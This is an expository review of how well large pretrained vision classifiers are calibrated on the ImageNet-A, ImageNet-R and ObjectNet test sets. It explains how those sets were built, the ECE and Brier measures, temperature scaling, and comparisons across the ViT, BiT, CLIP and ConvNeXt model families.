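# Calibration of large pretrained vision models on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

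## The test images, and how confidence is checked against accuracy

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list and gives a probability for that label, called its confidence. A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. People who build on classifiers need calibration nearly as much as accuracy. For example, a hospital can pass a scan to a doctor whenever a diagnostic network's confidence is low, but that only helps if low-confidence answers are often wrong.

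Researchers have long compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Training and validation images come from the same collection, so a good validation score is weak evidence that a model will do well on other kinds of images. In 2019 and 2020, two research groups released test sets that introduce a distribution shift, a systematic difference between the test images and the training images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a standard network misclassifies. ImageNet-R contains renditions, which are depictions of objects in other media, such as paintings, toys or sculptures. ObjectNet contains household objects in unusual poses and places.

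Classifiers available when ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet were released lost most of their accuracy on all three. Models pretrained on far larger collections, up to billions of web images, have recovered much of it. Some are convolutional networks, which build up a description of the image from small local filters, and others are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Zero-shot image-text models such as CLIP learn to match images with captions, then classify an image by comparing it with the class names written as text. Researchers disagree about whether these models' confidence became more reliable as their accuracy improved.

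### Building the three test sets

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified photograph that people label easily and a given classifier gets wrong. To collect thousands of them for *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They wanted any mistake to be a serious one, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes such as "snow leopard", classes whose look had changed since 2012 such as "iPod", abstract classes such as "spiral", and overlapping classes such as "honeycomb" and "bee".

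The photographs came from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own pictures. The researchers avoided search engines because convolutional networks help rank the results, which could have hidden the blind spots they were looking for. Two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, classified ten crops of every image. The researchers discarded an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each particular confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, at most 15 times, and then picked the final images by hand. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 after basic filtering, shortlisted 1,452 and kept 80.

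The resulting set has 7,500 images, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 2.2% of them right. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNeXt-50, a related network, on the 200 classes alone. It scored 89.2% on ordinary ImageNet images of those classes and 1.3% on the new set. Because they filtered the images against a ResNet-50, part of that drop, and part of the miscalibration that goes with it, comes from the selection. But DenseNet-121, a different convolutional design that played no part in the selection, also gets only about 2% right. ResNet-50 is highly confident in some of its mistakes. It gave 99.94% to "jack-o'-lantern" for a photograph of a candle with no pumpkin in it.

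ImageNet-R has no such filter. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr, by pairing class names with words like "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the true matches, and graduate students then removed wrong labels and images with more than one label. The images differ sharply from ImageNet's because ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. ResNet-50's error rate is 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

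ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each have 200 classes, but the two sets only partly overlap. Flamingos appear in both, snow leopards only in ImageNet-R and academic gowns only in ImageNet-A. The two lists are easy to mix up. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) prints the ImageNet-R list under the ImageNet-A heading, with the correct list directly below it.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues at MIT and IBM published ObjectNet in 2019 as a test set with experimental controls. In ordinary photo collections a chair usually stands upright in a room with a table, so a classifier can use the table to help recognise the chair. They therefore paid crowd workers to photograph objects at home under instructions that randomised the room, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, but only the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet, with about 18,600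 images, can test an ImageNet classifier. The objects are rarely hidden or cropped, yet classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on other benchmarks. ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning model parameters on it, including parameters that correct the model's confidence.

All three sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so evaluators have to decide how to treat the model's outputs for the others. Usually they ignore them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this for ImageNet-R, and uses the ImageNet validation images of the same 200 classes as its clean baseline. The choice affects confidence as well as accuracy, because the probabilities must sum to one over the remaining classes.

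### From scores to a probability

For each image a classifier computes one raw score, or logit, per class. A formula called softmax turns the scores $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ for $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(z^{(k)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z^{(j)})}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier picks the first class with 84% confidence. Image-text models apply softmax to scores for how well the image matches each class name.

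The formula turns the model's outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and training pushes them towards the right labels on the training images. Neither guarantees that 84% of the answers given with 84% confidence will be right on new images, so one has to check by counting the correct answers.

### Measures of calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's answer, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

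$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set can check calibration exactly, because almost no two images receive exactly the same confidence. Predictions are therefore usually sorted into bins of similar confidence, and each bin's average confidence is compared with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every bin lies on the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal, where accuracy is lower than confidence, and underconfident in bins above it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

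Expected calibration error, or ECE, fixes that by weighting each gap by the bin's size. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf its average confidence.

For example, a classifier might label 100 images, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.5. If it gets 45 of the 60 right, its accuracy on that group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence. If it gets 20 of the 40 right, its accuracy is 0.5, which matches its confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the images, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%.

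ECE has no sign, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The signed confidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction. In the example, average confidence is 74% and accuracy is 65%, a gap of +9 points. This equals the ECE because no bin was underconfident. If the classifier had instead got 26 of the 40 doubtful images right, its answers on those images would have been underconfident, with 0.5 confidence and 0.65 accuracy. The ECE would have risen to 15%, while the signed gap would have shrunk to +3 points, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed gap but add up in the ECE.

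Two relatives of ECE appear in the early papers. Maximum calibration error takes the worst bin alone, 15% in the original example. Root-mean-square calibration error, the measure in the ImageNet-A paper, squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\bigl(\mathbb{P}(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) - c\bigr)^2\right]}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence. The RMS calibration error in the example is 11.6%. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so on the same bins this error is never smaller than the ECE, and values of the two measures are not directly comparable.

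These measures do not show whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that gave 0.65 to all 100 answers would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone find the 35 mistakes. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised for weather forecasts, takes this into account. In its simplest form it averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. (The full version does the same for every class, not only the top one.) In the example, the 45 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, the 15 wrong ones 0.81 each, and the 40 answers at 0.5 0.25 each, for an average of 0.226. This average is the sum of the mean squared calibration gap, 0.0135, and a term that measures how poorly the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, 0.2125. The constant classifier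 would have no calibration gap but a worse score, 0.2275.

Negative log-likelihood is also the quantity that most classifiers minimise in training. For each image it takes the probability given to the true class, and it adds up the negative logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat{\pi}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Negative log-likelihood is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. It rises sharply for confident mistakes, from 0.69 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.5 to 4.6 when it gives 0.01. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score both depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model can score better on either one even if its calibration is worse.

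Other measures assess only ranking, that is, whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. This is called failure detection, and a model that abstains on its least confident cases is doing selective prediction. In the ImageNet-A paper, Hendrycks and colleagues let a classifier answer only the share of images on which it was most confident, and measured its accuracy on that share as they varied it from almost none of the images to all of them. The area under the resulting curve, which they call AURRA, is the average accuracy over all response rates. If confidence carried no information about correctness, AURRA would equal the plain accuracy.

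### Temperature scaling

The commonest repair for bad confidence is to divide every raw score by one positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z^{(k)}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z^{(j)}/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. In the three-class case above, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63, while a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.98. Dividing the scores by a positive number does not change which one is highest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. One chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on labelled images held out from training.

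Temperature scaling is the simplest form of post-hoc recalibration, meaning correction after training. Guo and colleagues describe it as a one-parameter version of Platt scaling, an older method that fits a slope and an offset. They found it surprisingly effective on most datasets compared with more flexible corrections such as histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. However, these methods assume that the held-out images used to fit them come from the same distribution as the test images, and ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet are designed to break that assumption.

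### Early findings, 2017 to 2019

Older, smaller networks were fairly well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Changing one factor at a time, they found that ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, added batch normalisation (a technique that steadies training), or weakened weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

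Their explanation of the pattern is still plausible. Once a large network gets nearly every training image right, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident in answers that are already correct. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log-likelihood got worse, so the network's predicted probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved.

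These results concern test images that resemble the training images. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied what happens when the two differ. They measured the accuracy and calibration of classifiers on copies of the test images with rising levels of noise, blur and other artificial damage. Both got worse as the damage increased. A temperature fitted on clean images worked well on clean test images but lost its effectiveness as the damage grew. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked better on damaged images than the other methods they tried. Artificial damage is a narrow kind of shift, and all the networks were small by today's standards, but the study created a strong expectation that calibration worsens when accuracy does.

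In the ImageNet-A paper, Hendrycks and colleagues measured root-mean-square calibration error and AURRA for several convolutional networks on natural photographs. Larger networks did better on both measures, as did networks with Squeeze-and-Excitation, an add-on that lets a layer reweight its features according to the whole image. Guo and colleagues had found that larger networks were worse calibrated, and the test images probably account for much of the difference. When a network classifies only 2% of the images correctly, its calibration error is close to its average confidence, and any gain in accuracy reduces that error even if confidence stays the same. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was already high, and confidence grew more than accuracy as networks got larger.

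Orhan (2019), in *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, gave the first figures for a model with very large-scale pretraining. The ResNeXt WSL models are wide convolutional networks that Facebook trained on about a billion Instagram images, with hashtags as rough labels (weakly supervised learning, or WSL), then fine-tuned on ImageNet and released. One of them has exactly the same architecture as a ResNeXt trained on ImageNet alone, so any difference between those two must come from the training data. The table gives percentages, and lower calibration error and higher AURRA are better.

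| Model (ResNeXt-101) | Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-A accuracy | RMS calibration error, ImageNet-A | AURRA, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32x8d | none | 79.3 | 10.2 | 54.5 | 12.3 |
| 32x8d | Instagram | 82.2 | 45.4 | 26.8 | 66.3 |
| 32x16d | Instagram | 84.2 | 53.1 | 22.8 | 75.0 |
| 32x32d | Instagram | 85.1 | 58.1 | 19.0 | 80.2 |
| 32x48d | Instagram | 85.4 | 61.0 | 17.6 | 82.4 |

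With the architecture held fixed, Instagram pretraining added 2.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 35.2 on ImageNet-A, and it halved the calibration error. AURRA rises with accuracy even if confidence is no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The ImageNet-only model was 10.2% accurate, and at that accuracy a useless ranking would score 10.2 and a perfect one about 33.5. Its score of 12.3 is near the bottom of that range, so its confidence hardly separated its few right answers from its many wrong ones. The largest Instagram model scored 82.4, about 70% of the way up its range of 61.0 to about 91, so ranking improved as well as accuracy.

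An error of 17.6% is still large, and Orhan measured calibration only on ImageNet-A, in one family of convolutional networks. The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement in calibration merely reflects higher accuracy, because the two improved together at every step.

### How far accuracy has recovered

Before large-scale pretraining, attempts to improve accuracy had uneven results. Basart records that a ResNet-50 trained on stylised or distorted images stayed below 4% on ImageNet-A. Changing the architecture helped more. The convolutional Res2Net-152 reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, reached 28.2%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet with about 14 million images, raised ResNet-50 from 2.2% to 11.4%.

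The results on ImageNet-R were almost the opposite. ImageNet-21K pretraining cut ResNet-50's error only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while combining two distortion methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut it to 53.2%. Instagram pretraining had a far larger effect, cutting a ResNeXt-101's error from 57.5% to 24.2%. Basart warns that Instagram is full of cartoons, tattoos and toys, so without the training images nobody can tell whether ImageNet-R is a shift for such a model. The same warning applies to nearly every later model trained on web images.

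CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, showed a large recovery in accuracy on these test sets. Radford and colleagues compared its largest version, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 that had the same 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet scored 2.7% and CLIP 77.1%. The scores were 37.7% and 88.9% on ImageNet-R, and 32.6% and 72.3% on ObjectNet. Baseline scores vary by a few points between papers (the ImageNet-A paper reports 4.7% for ResNet-101), but these gaps are much larger.

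Later image-text models reached higher zero-shot accuracy. Google's CoCa scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R in 2022, and Meta's Perception Encoder, from April 2025, scored 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 88.2% on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder still misclassifies about 555 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and a user would want its confidence to be low on those.

### Four views on calibration

Four views on what happened to confidence during this recovery recur in the literature, some of them compatible. The first is that calibration improved along with accuracy, so the best recent models are also the best calibrated, on both shifted and ordinary images. The second is that the training recipe, meaning the data, image distortions, loss and fine-tuning, matters more than whether the network is convolutional or a transformer. The third is that good calibration under shift comes from two errors cancelling.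 A model that is underconfident on ordinary images loses more accuracy than confidence on hard ones, and the two happen to match. The fourth is that low calibration error may not be enough, since an average over thousands of predictions can look fine while some wrong answers still carry very high confidence.

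## The view that calibration improved along with accuracy

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that networks were making fewer mistakes but their confidence was becoming less reliable. If that trend had continued, the large pretrained models that recovered much of the accuracy lost on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R would also have the least reliable confidence. The best evidence that it did not continue is *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), in which Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues at Google compared a large collection of classifiers. They concluded that the most accurate recent ones were also among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened least when the images changed.

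### How the comparison worked

Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models from 16 families. Networks in a family share a design and a training method but differ in size or amount of training. The main comparison covers seven of these families.

| Family | Type of network | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | vision transformer | large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | neither convolutions nor attention | large labelled collections |
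| BiT | ResNet (convolutional) | large labelled collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNeXt (convolutional) | social media images with hashtags |
| SimCLR | ResNet (convolutional) | images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or vision transformer | images with captions |
| AlexNet | early convolutional network | none |

MLP-Mixer splits the image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention. CLIP was evaluated zero-shot. Every other model was either trained from scratch on ImageNet or pretrained and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

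The team tested each model on ImageNet validation images, which they call in-distribution because they resemble the training images. They also tested on four shifted sets, but not on ObjectNet. ImageNet-C consists of validation images with 15 types of artificial damage, such as blur and compression, at five severities. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs, collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure. The other two sets were ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, for which the team kept only the scores of the 200 relevant classes.

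They fitted one temperature per model on a random 20% of the ImageNet validation images (10,000) and computed in-distribution results on the other 40,000. They never refitted the temperature on shifted images, so their ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A results show how well a correction fitted on ordinary photographs carries over. They reported ECE with and without the correction because average over- or underconfidence can come from incidental choices, such as training length, and can hide more lasting differences between model families. The number of bins can reverse the apparent trend between ECE and accuracy, so they always considered ECE and accuracy together.

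### Which families did best

On ordinary images and without any correction, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT combined high accuracy with low ECE, and did far better than AlexNet or the networks that Guo and colleagues had measured. After temperature scaling, BiT, which is a ResNet, had calibration in line with the ResNets of 2017, while ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy. SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL were worse calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy.

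The team asked which models were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated. The largest ViT and MLP-Mixer models usually were. This standard avoids having to decide how to weigh accuracy against ECE.

Model size had opposite effects on calibration for ordinary and heavily corrupted images. In-distribution, the larger models in most families were more accurate but had slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling, as Guo and colleagues' results would suggest. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, with larger versions both more accurate and better calibrated. On ImageNet-C, classification error and ECE both rose with corruption severity, but more slowly for larger models. At high severities, the larger models in most families were therefore better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. ECE also rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for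 the other families. In the three best families, ECE changed much less than accuracy did, and Minderer and colleagues concluded that for such models the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

Minderer and colleagues found that architectures ranked much the same under natural shifts as on ImageNet. Models that were Pareto-optimal on ImageNet stayed so on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and more accurate models tended to have lower ECE on these sets. Ovadia and colleagues, who compared methods for improving calibration, had not found that the in-distribution ranking carried over. Minderer and colleagues thought one could "reasonably hope" that the ranking of architectures would hold under unforeseen shifts too.

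For some families a simple curve described the relation between the two errors well. With $x$ for classification error and $y$ for ECE,

$$y = a x^k$$

where $a$ and $k$ are constants fitted to each family. Families had different constants, so two models with the same accuracy could have quite different ECEs if they came from different families.

The team also checked whether ViT and MLP-Mixer looked good merely because they were accurate. They fitted a straight line that predicts a model's Brier score from its classification error, measured how far each model fell above or below the line, and did the same with negative log-likelihood. The families kept largely the same order. This is the paper's best evidence that something besides accuracy separates them, because the comparison removes the part of each score that accuracy predicts.

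### Pretraining data and the BiT experiment

ViT and MLP-Mixer might be well calibrated because Google pretrained them on huge datasets. To test this, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21K (12.8 million) and JFT-300, a private Google dataset of about 300 million labelled images. All figures are ECE on ordinary ImageNet images after temperature scaling.

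| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | JFT-300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 (50 layers, normal width) | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| BiT-R101x3 (101 layers, triple width) | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

For the smaller network, more than 200 times as much data made no difference to ECE. For the larger one, ECE went up and then down as the data increased. More data made the models more accurate, especially the larger ones.

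Larger pretraining datasets usually come with longer training, so Minderer and colleagues also varied each while holding the other fixed. Dataset size had no consistent effect on ECE. Longer training made models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. In one pair of R101x3 models, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. No BiT model matched ViT's combinations of accuracy and calibration, however much data it was pretrained on. The team inferred that neither model size nor pretraining fully explains the gap between families, and suggested that architecture is a major cause.

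These experiments used only ordinary ImageNet images, which limits what they can show about ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Orhan held the architecture fixed and found that Instagram pretraining halved the calibration error on ImageNet-A. He used a different measure and no temperature scaling, so the two results don't contradict each other. But pretraining data may matter a good deal under distribution shift even if it matters little on ordinary ImageNet images.

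### Accuracy against calibration in selective prediction

Within a family, a user often has to choose between a more accurate model and a better calibrated one. Minderer and colleagues worked through this choice for selective prediction. A wrong answer has one cost and an abstention has another, usually smaller, such as a doctor's time. The average cost per image is

$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{wrong}} \times (\text{share answered wrongly}) + c_{\text{abstain}} \times (\text{share passed on})$$

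They compared BiT-R152x4 (936 million parameters) with BiT-R50x1 (25.5 million). The large model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. They computed each model's cost over a grid of cost ratios and abstention rates. At every cost ratio they tried, the large model had the lower cost for abstention rates up to about 70%. A model that abstains on more than 70% of its cases is seldom useful, so they advised choosing the more accurate model whatever the difference in calibration.

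Other pairs gave similar results. The larger of two ViT models had a lower error rate (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% against 1.0%), and its cost was lower everywhere on the grid. A harder test paired ViT-B/32 with a ResNeXt-WSL model that was 3 points more accurate but had an ECE 3 points higher. The ResNeXt still had the lower cost in most settings. The team repeated the comparisons on ImageNet-R, where the more accurate model also usually had the lower cost.

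This advice is sound for the case they modelled, but calibration matters little in that case. Suppose two models each abstain on their 20 least confident images out of 100. Both receive the same penalty for abstaining, so any difference in their total penalty depends only on how many of the other 80 answers are wrong. That number depends on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks the images. It doesn't depend on whether answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, because each model would abstain on the same 20 images if all its confidences were lower but in the same order.

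Calibration matters when the user sets the cut-off by taking the model's confidence at face value. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as an abstention, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in ten, so the user sets the cut-off at 90% confidence. An overconfident model will then answer on many images where it should have abstained. Minderer and colleagues varied the cost ratio and the abstention rate independently, so their comparison does not cover this case. They noted that real cost structures are more complex and may give different results.

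### Later support from Plex and ViT-22B

Two later Google papers extended the evidence to other models. In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) added two components to vision transformers. The first, BatchEnsemble, imitates an ensemble using fewer resources by having several virtual networks share one set of weights, which each network rescales with a few numbers of its own. The second is an output layer that models how noisy the labels are likely to be for each image. They pretrained models of three sizes, from about 22 million to 325 million parameters, on either ImageNet-21K or JFT.

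Tran and colleagues reported ECE averaged over six shifted test sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-C, and two sets whose labels record disagreement among human annotators. Larger models had a lower average ECE, as did models pretrained on JFT rather than ImageNet-21K, and the added components lowered it by roughly 3%. The benefit from JFT seems to conflict with the BiT experiment, but Tran and colleagues tested transformers on shifted images without recalibrating them, while the BiT figures are for ordinary images after temperature scaling.

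An average over six sets cannot show how a model did on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R alone, but Tran and colleagues also reported accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score separately for the four ImageNet variants. Larger models generally did better on all three measures, and the largest model with JFT pretraining and the Plex components did best. Because negative log-likelihood and the Brier score both reward accuracy, these results show that the predicted probabilities improved overall, but not how much of the improvement was in calibration. Neither set of results includes ObjectNet, although it was on their list of test sets.

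Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained ViT-22B, then the largest vision transformer, on about 4 billion images from an extended JFT. They measured calibration with the same set-up as Minderer and colleagues, including the 20% split for fitting the temperature. On ordinary ImageNet images, ViT-22B had a better combination of error rate and ECE than earlier models, with and without temperature scaling.

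The ViT-22B paper measures the model's calibration under shift only on ImageNet-C. Its table shows averages over corruption types and severities, and includes attempts to add the Plex components to ViT-22B.

| Model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/32 | 70.1% | 1.28 | 5% |
| Plex-L/32 | 71.3% | 1.21 | 2% |
| ViT-22B | 83.7% | 0.63 | 1% |
| Plex-22B, BatchEnsemble output layer | 81.0% | 0.98 | 18% |
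| Plex-22B, label-noise output layer | 80.9% | 0.97 | 17% |

An ECE of 1% on damaged images is very low, as the view predicts for a highly accurate model. ViT-22B has about 70 times as many parameters as ViT-L/32, but it also uses smaller image patches, so the extra parameters may not explain all of the improvement.

Djolonga and colleagues reported only accuracy for ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. After fine-tuning at the same image resolution as in the calibration tests, ViT-22B scored 88.0%, 94.4% and 74.6%. A much smaller transformer, ViT-L/16, scored 78.7%, 90.3% and 65.7%. These figures don't show whether ViT-22B's confidence was lower on the quarter of ObjectNet images that it got wrong.

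In one of their results, which ran against the trend, ViT-22B had a worse negative log-likelihood than ViT-L/32 (1.21 against 1.09) on ImageNet ReaL-H, a version of the validation set whose labels record how far human annotators disagreed. A model can have well-calibrated top answers and still spread the rest of its probability over the wrong alternatives. ECE doesn't detect this because it is calculated only from the top answer.

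The three papers are not independent confirmations. Dustin Tran co-wrote all three, several other people co-wrote two, and all three used Google's robustness software. JFT is private, so nobody outside Google can repeat the pretraining. The measurements may well be right, but replications by other groups would be stronger evidence than a fourth paper from the same group.

### Whether architecture is the cause

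Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture plays an important role in calibration, particularly the assumptions about space that convolutions build into a network. Their evidence is that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining explains the differences between families, and that the best calibrated families don't use convolutions.

The families also differ in their training recipes, including the optimiser, data augmentation, weight decay and fine-tuning settings. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT all learned from large labelled datasets, which makes them the fairest comparison in the study, but the team did not train a ResNet with ViT's recipe or the reverse. The 180 models are weaker evidence about architecture than their number suggests, because models in the same family share both a design and a recipe. They amount to at most 16 cases, only a few of which do without convolutions.

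The team trained the convolutional network EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into the training labels so that the network never learns to be completely certain. After temperature scaling, the version without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity of corruption in ImageNet-C. The architecture was the same throughout, so the training recipe alone changed even the part of the error that a single temperature cannot remove. Later results with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of the transformer's design and training recipe, give further reason to doubt that convolutions were the problem.

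### Whether accuracy brings calibration with it

The broader claim is that work on accuracy will continue to improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues based it on the correlation between accuracy and calibration across models and shifted test sets. Some of that correlation is arithmetic, as in the early ImageNet-A results, because raising an overconfident model's accuracy lowers its calibration error even if its confidence stays the same. For example, if two models are overconfident in every bin and both average 70% confidence, accuracies of 30% and 50% give them ECEs of 40% and 20%. The second model's confidence may still be no better at telling easy images from hard ones.

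The smaller gap still helps people using the model, since its confidence is closer to its accuracy. But accuracy and calibration would be correlated on hard test sets even if nothing about confidence had improved. Minderer and colleagues also note that random noise in a model's scores makes both its answers and its confidence worse, so classification error and calibration error should rise and fall together to some degree. Their comparison of model families by distance from the fitted line deals with part of this problem, but it does not show that making a given model more accurate would make it better calibrated.

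A better test is to change one thing about a model and measure both accuracy and calibration, and the results of such tests are mixed. Longer pretraining made BiT more accurate but worse calibrated on ordinary images. The Plex components made ViT-L/32 only 1.2 points more accurate on ImageNet-C, but cut its ECE from 5% to 2%. Tran and colleagues also found that a model's loss on its pretraining data closely predicted most measures of its later performance across their tasks, including accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar classes. It did not closely predict calibration, which they remarked "is not tied to predictive performance".

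The Plex-22B models are the clearest case of calibration getting much worse while accuracy fell only slightly. When Djolonga and colleagues added to ViT-22B the kinds of components that had helped smaller transformers, ECE on ImageNet-C rose from 1% to 17% or 18%, while accuracy fell less than 3 points, from 83.7% to about 81%. Pretraining the whole model again would have cost too much, so they added the components only at fine-tuning, which they suspected was the cause. They also suggested that the settings needed more tuning or that training was numerically unstable.

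## The view that training recipe matters more than architecture

Minderer and colleagues suspected that convolutions made ResNets less well calibrated, but their ResNets also had an older design and training recipe than their transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network published in 2022, removes most of that difference. It has no attention, the operation transformers use to relate image patches to each other, but its activation function, normalisation layers and much of its training recipe come from transformers. If convolutions cause poor calibration, ConvNeXt should be poorly calibrated too. Two groups found it about as well calibrated as transformers of similar accuracy, and sometimes better.

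### Modern convolutional networks against transformers

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared 13 publicly released models from two convolutional families, BiT and ConvNeXt, and two transformer families, ViT and Swin. Swin computes attention inside small windows that shift from layer to layer. All 13 models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

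The team used the released models as they were to see each family at its best. They criticised an earlier study that tried to be fair by giving a transformer and a ResNet-50 the same training. That study cut the transformer's training from 300 passes over the data to 100 and dropped its usual augmentation, which made the transformer much less accurate than the version people use.

The table shows five of the models. All figures are percentages, without temperature scaling.

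| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-A ECE | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | convolutional | 74.0 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 42.9 | 39.9 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 78.0 | 1.4 | 24.2 | 22.9 | 43.2 | 5.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer | 84.4 | 1.8 | 47.1 | 12.0 | 61.5 | 3.1 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | convolutional | 86.6 | 2.4 | 61.1 | 7.5 | 66.0 | 2.9 |
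| Swin-L | transformer | 85.8 | 5.5 | 59.5 | 6.2 | 64.2 | 2.1 |

On ImageNet-A, ECE falls from 42.9% for BiT-R50x1 (11% accuracy) to 6.2% for Swin-L (59.5% accuracy). ConvNeXt-XL has a slightly higher ECE than Swin-L and a lower one than either ViT. On ImageNet-R, ConvNeXt-XL, Swin-L and ViT-L/16 are within one percentage point of each other.

On ImageNet-R, calibration differs much more between the two convolutional families than between ConvNeXt and the transformers. BiT-R152x4, with 936 million parameters, has an ECE of 15.3%, while ConvNeXt-B, with 88 million, has 2.6%. Both were pretrained on the same dataset, so neither the number of parameters nor the presence of convolutions explains the difference.

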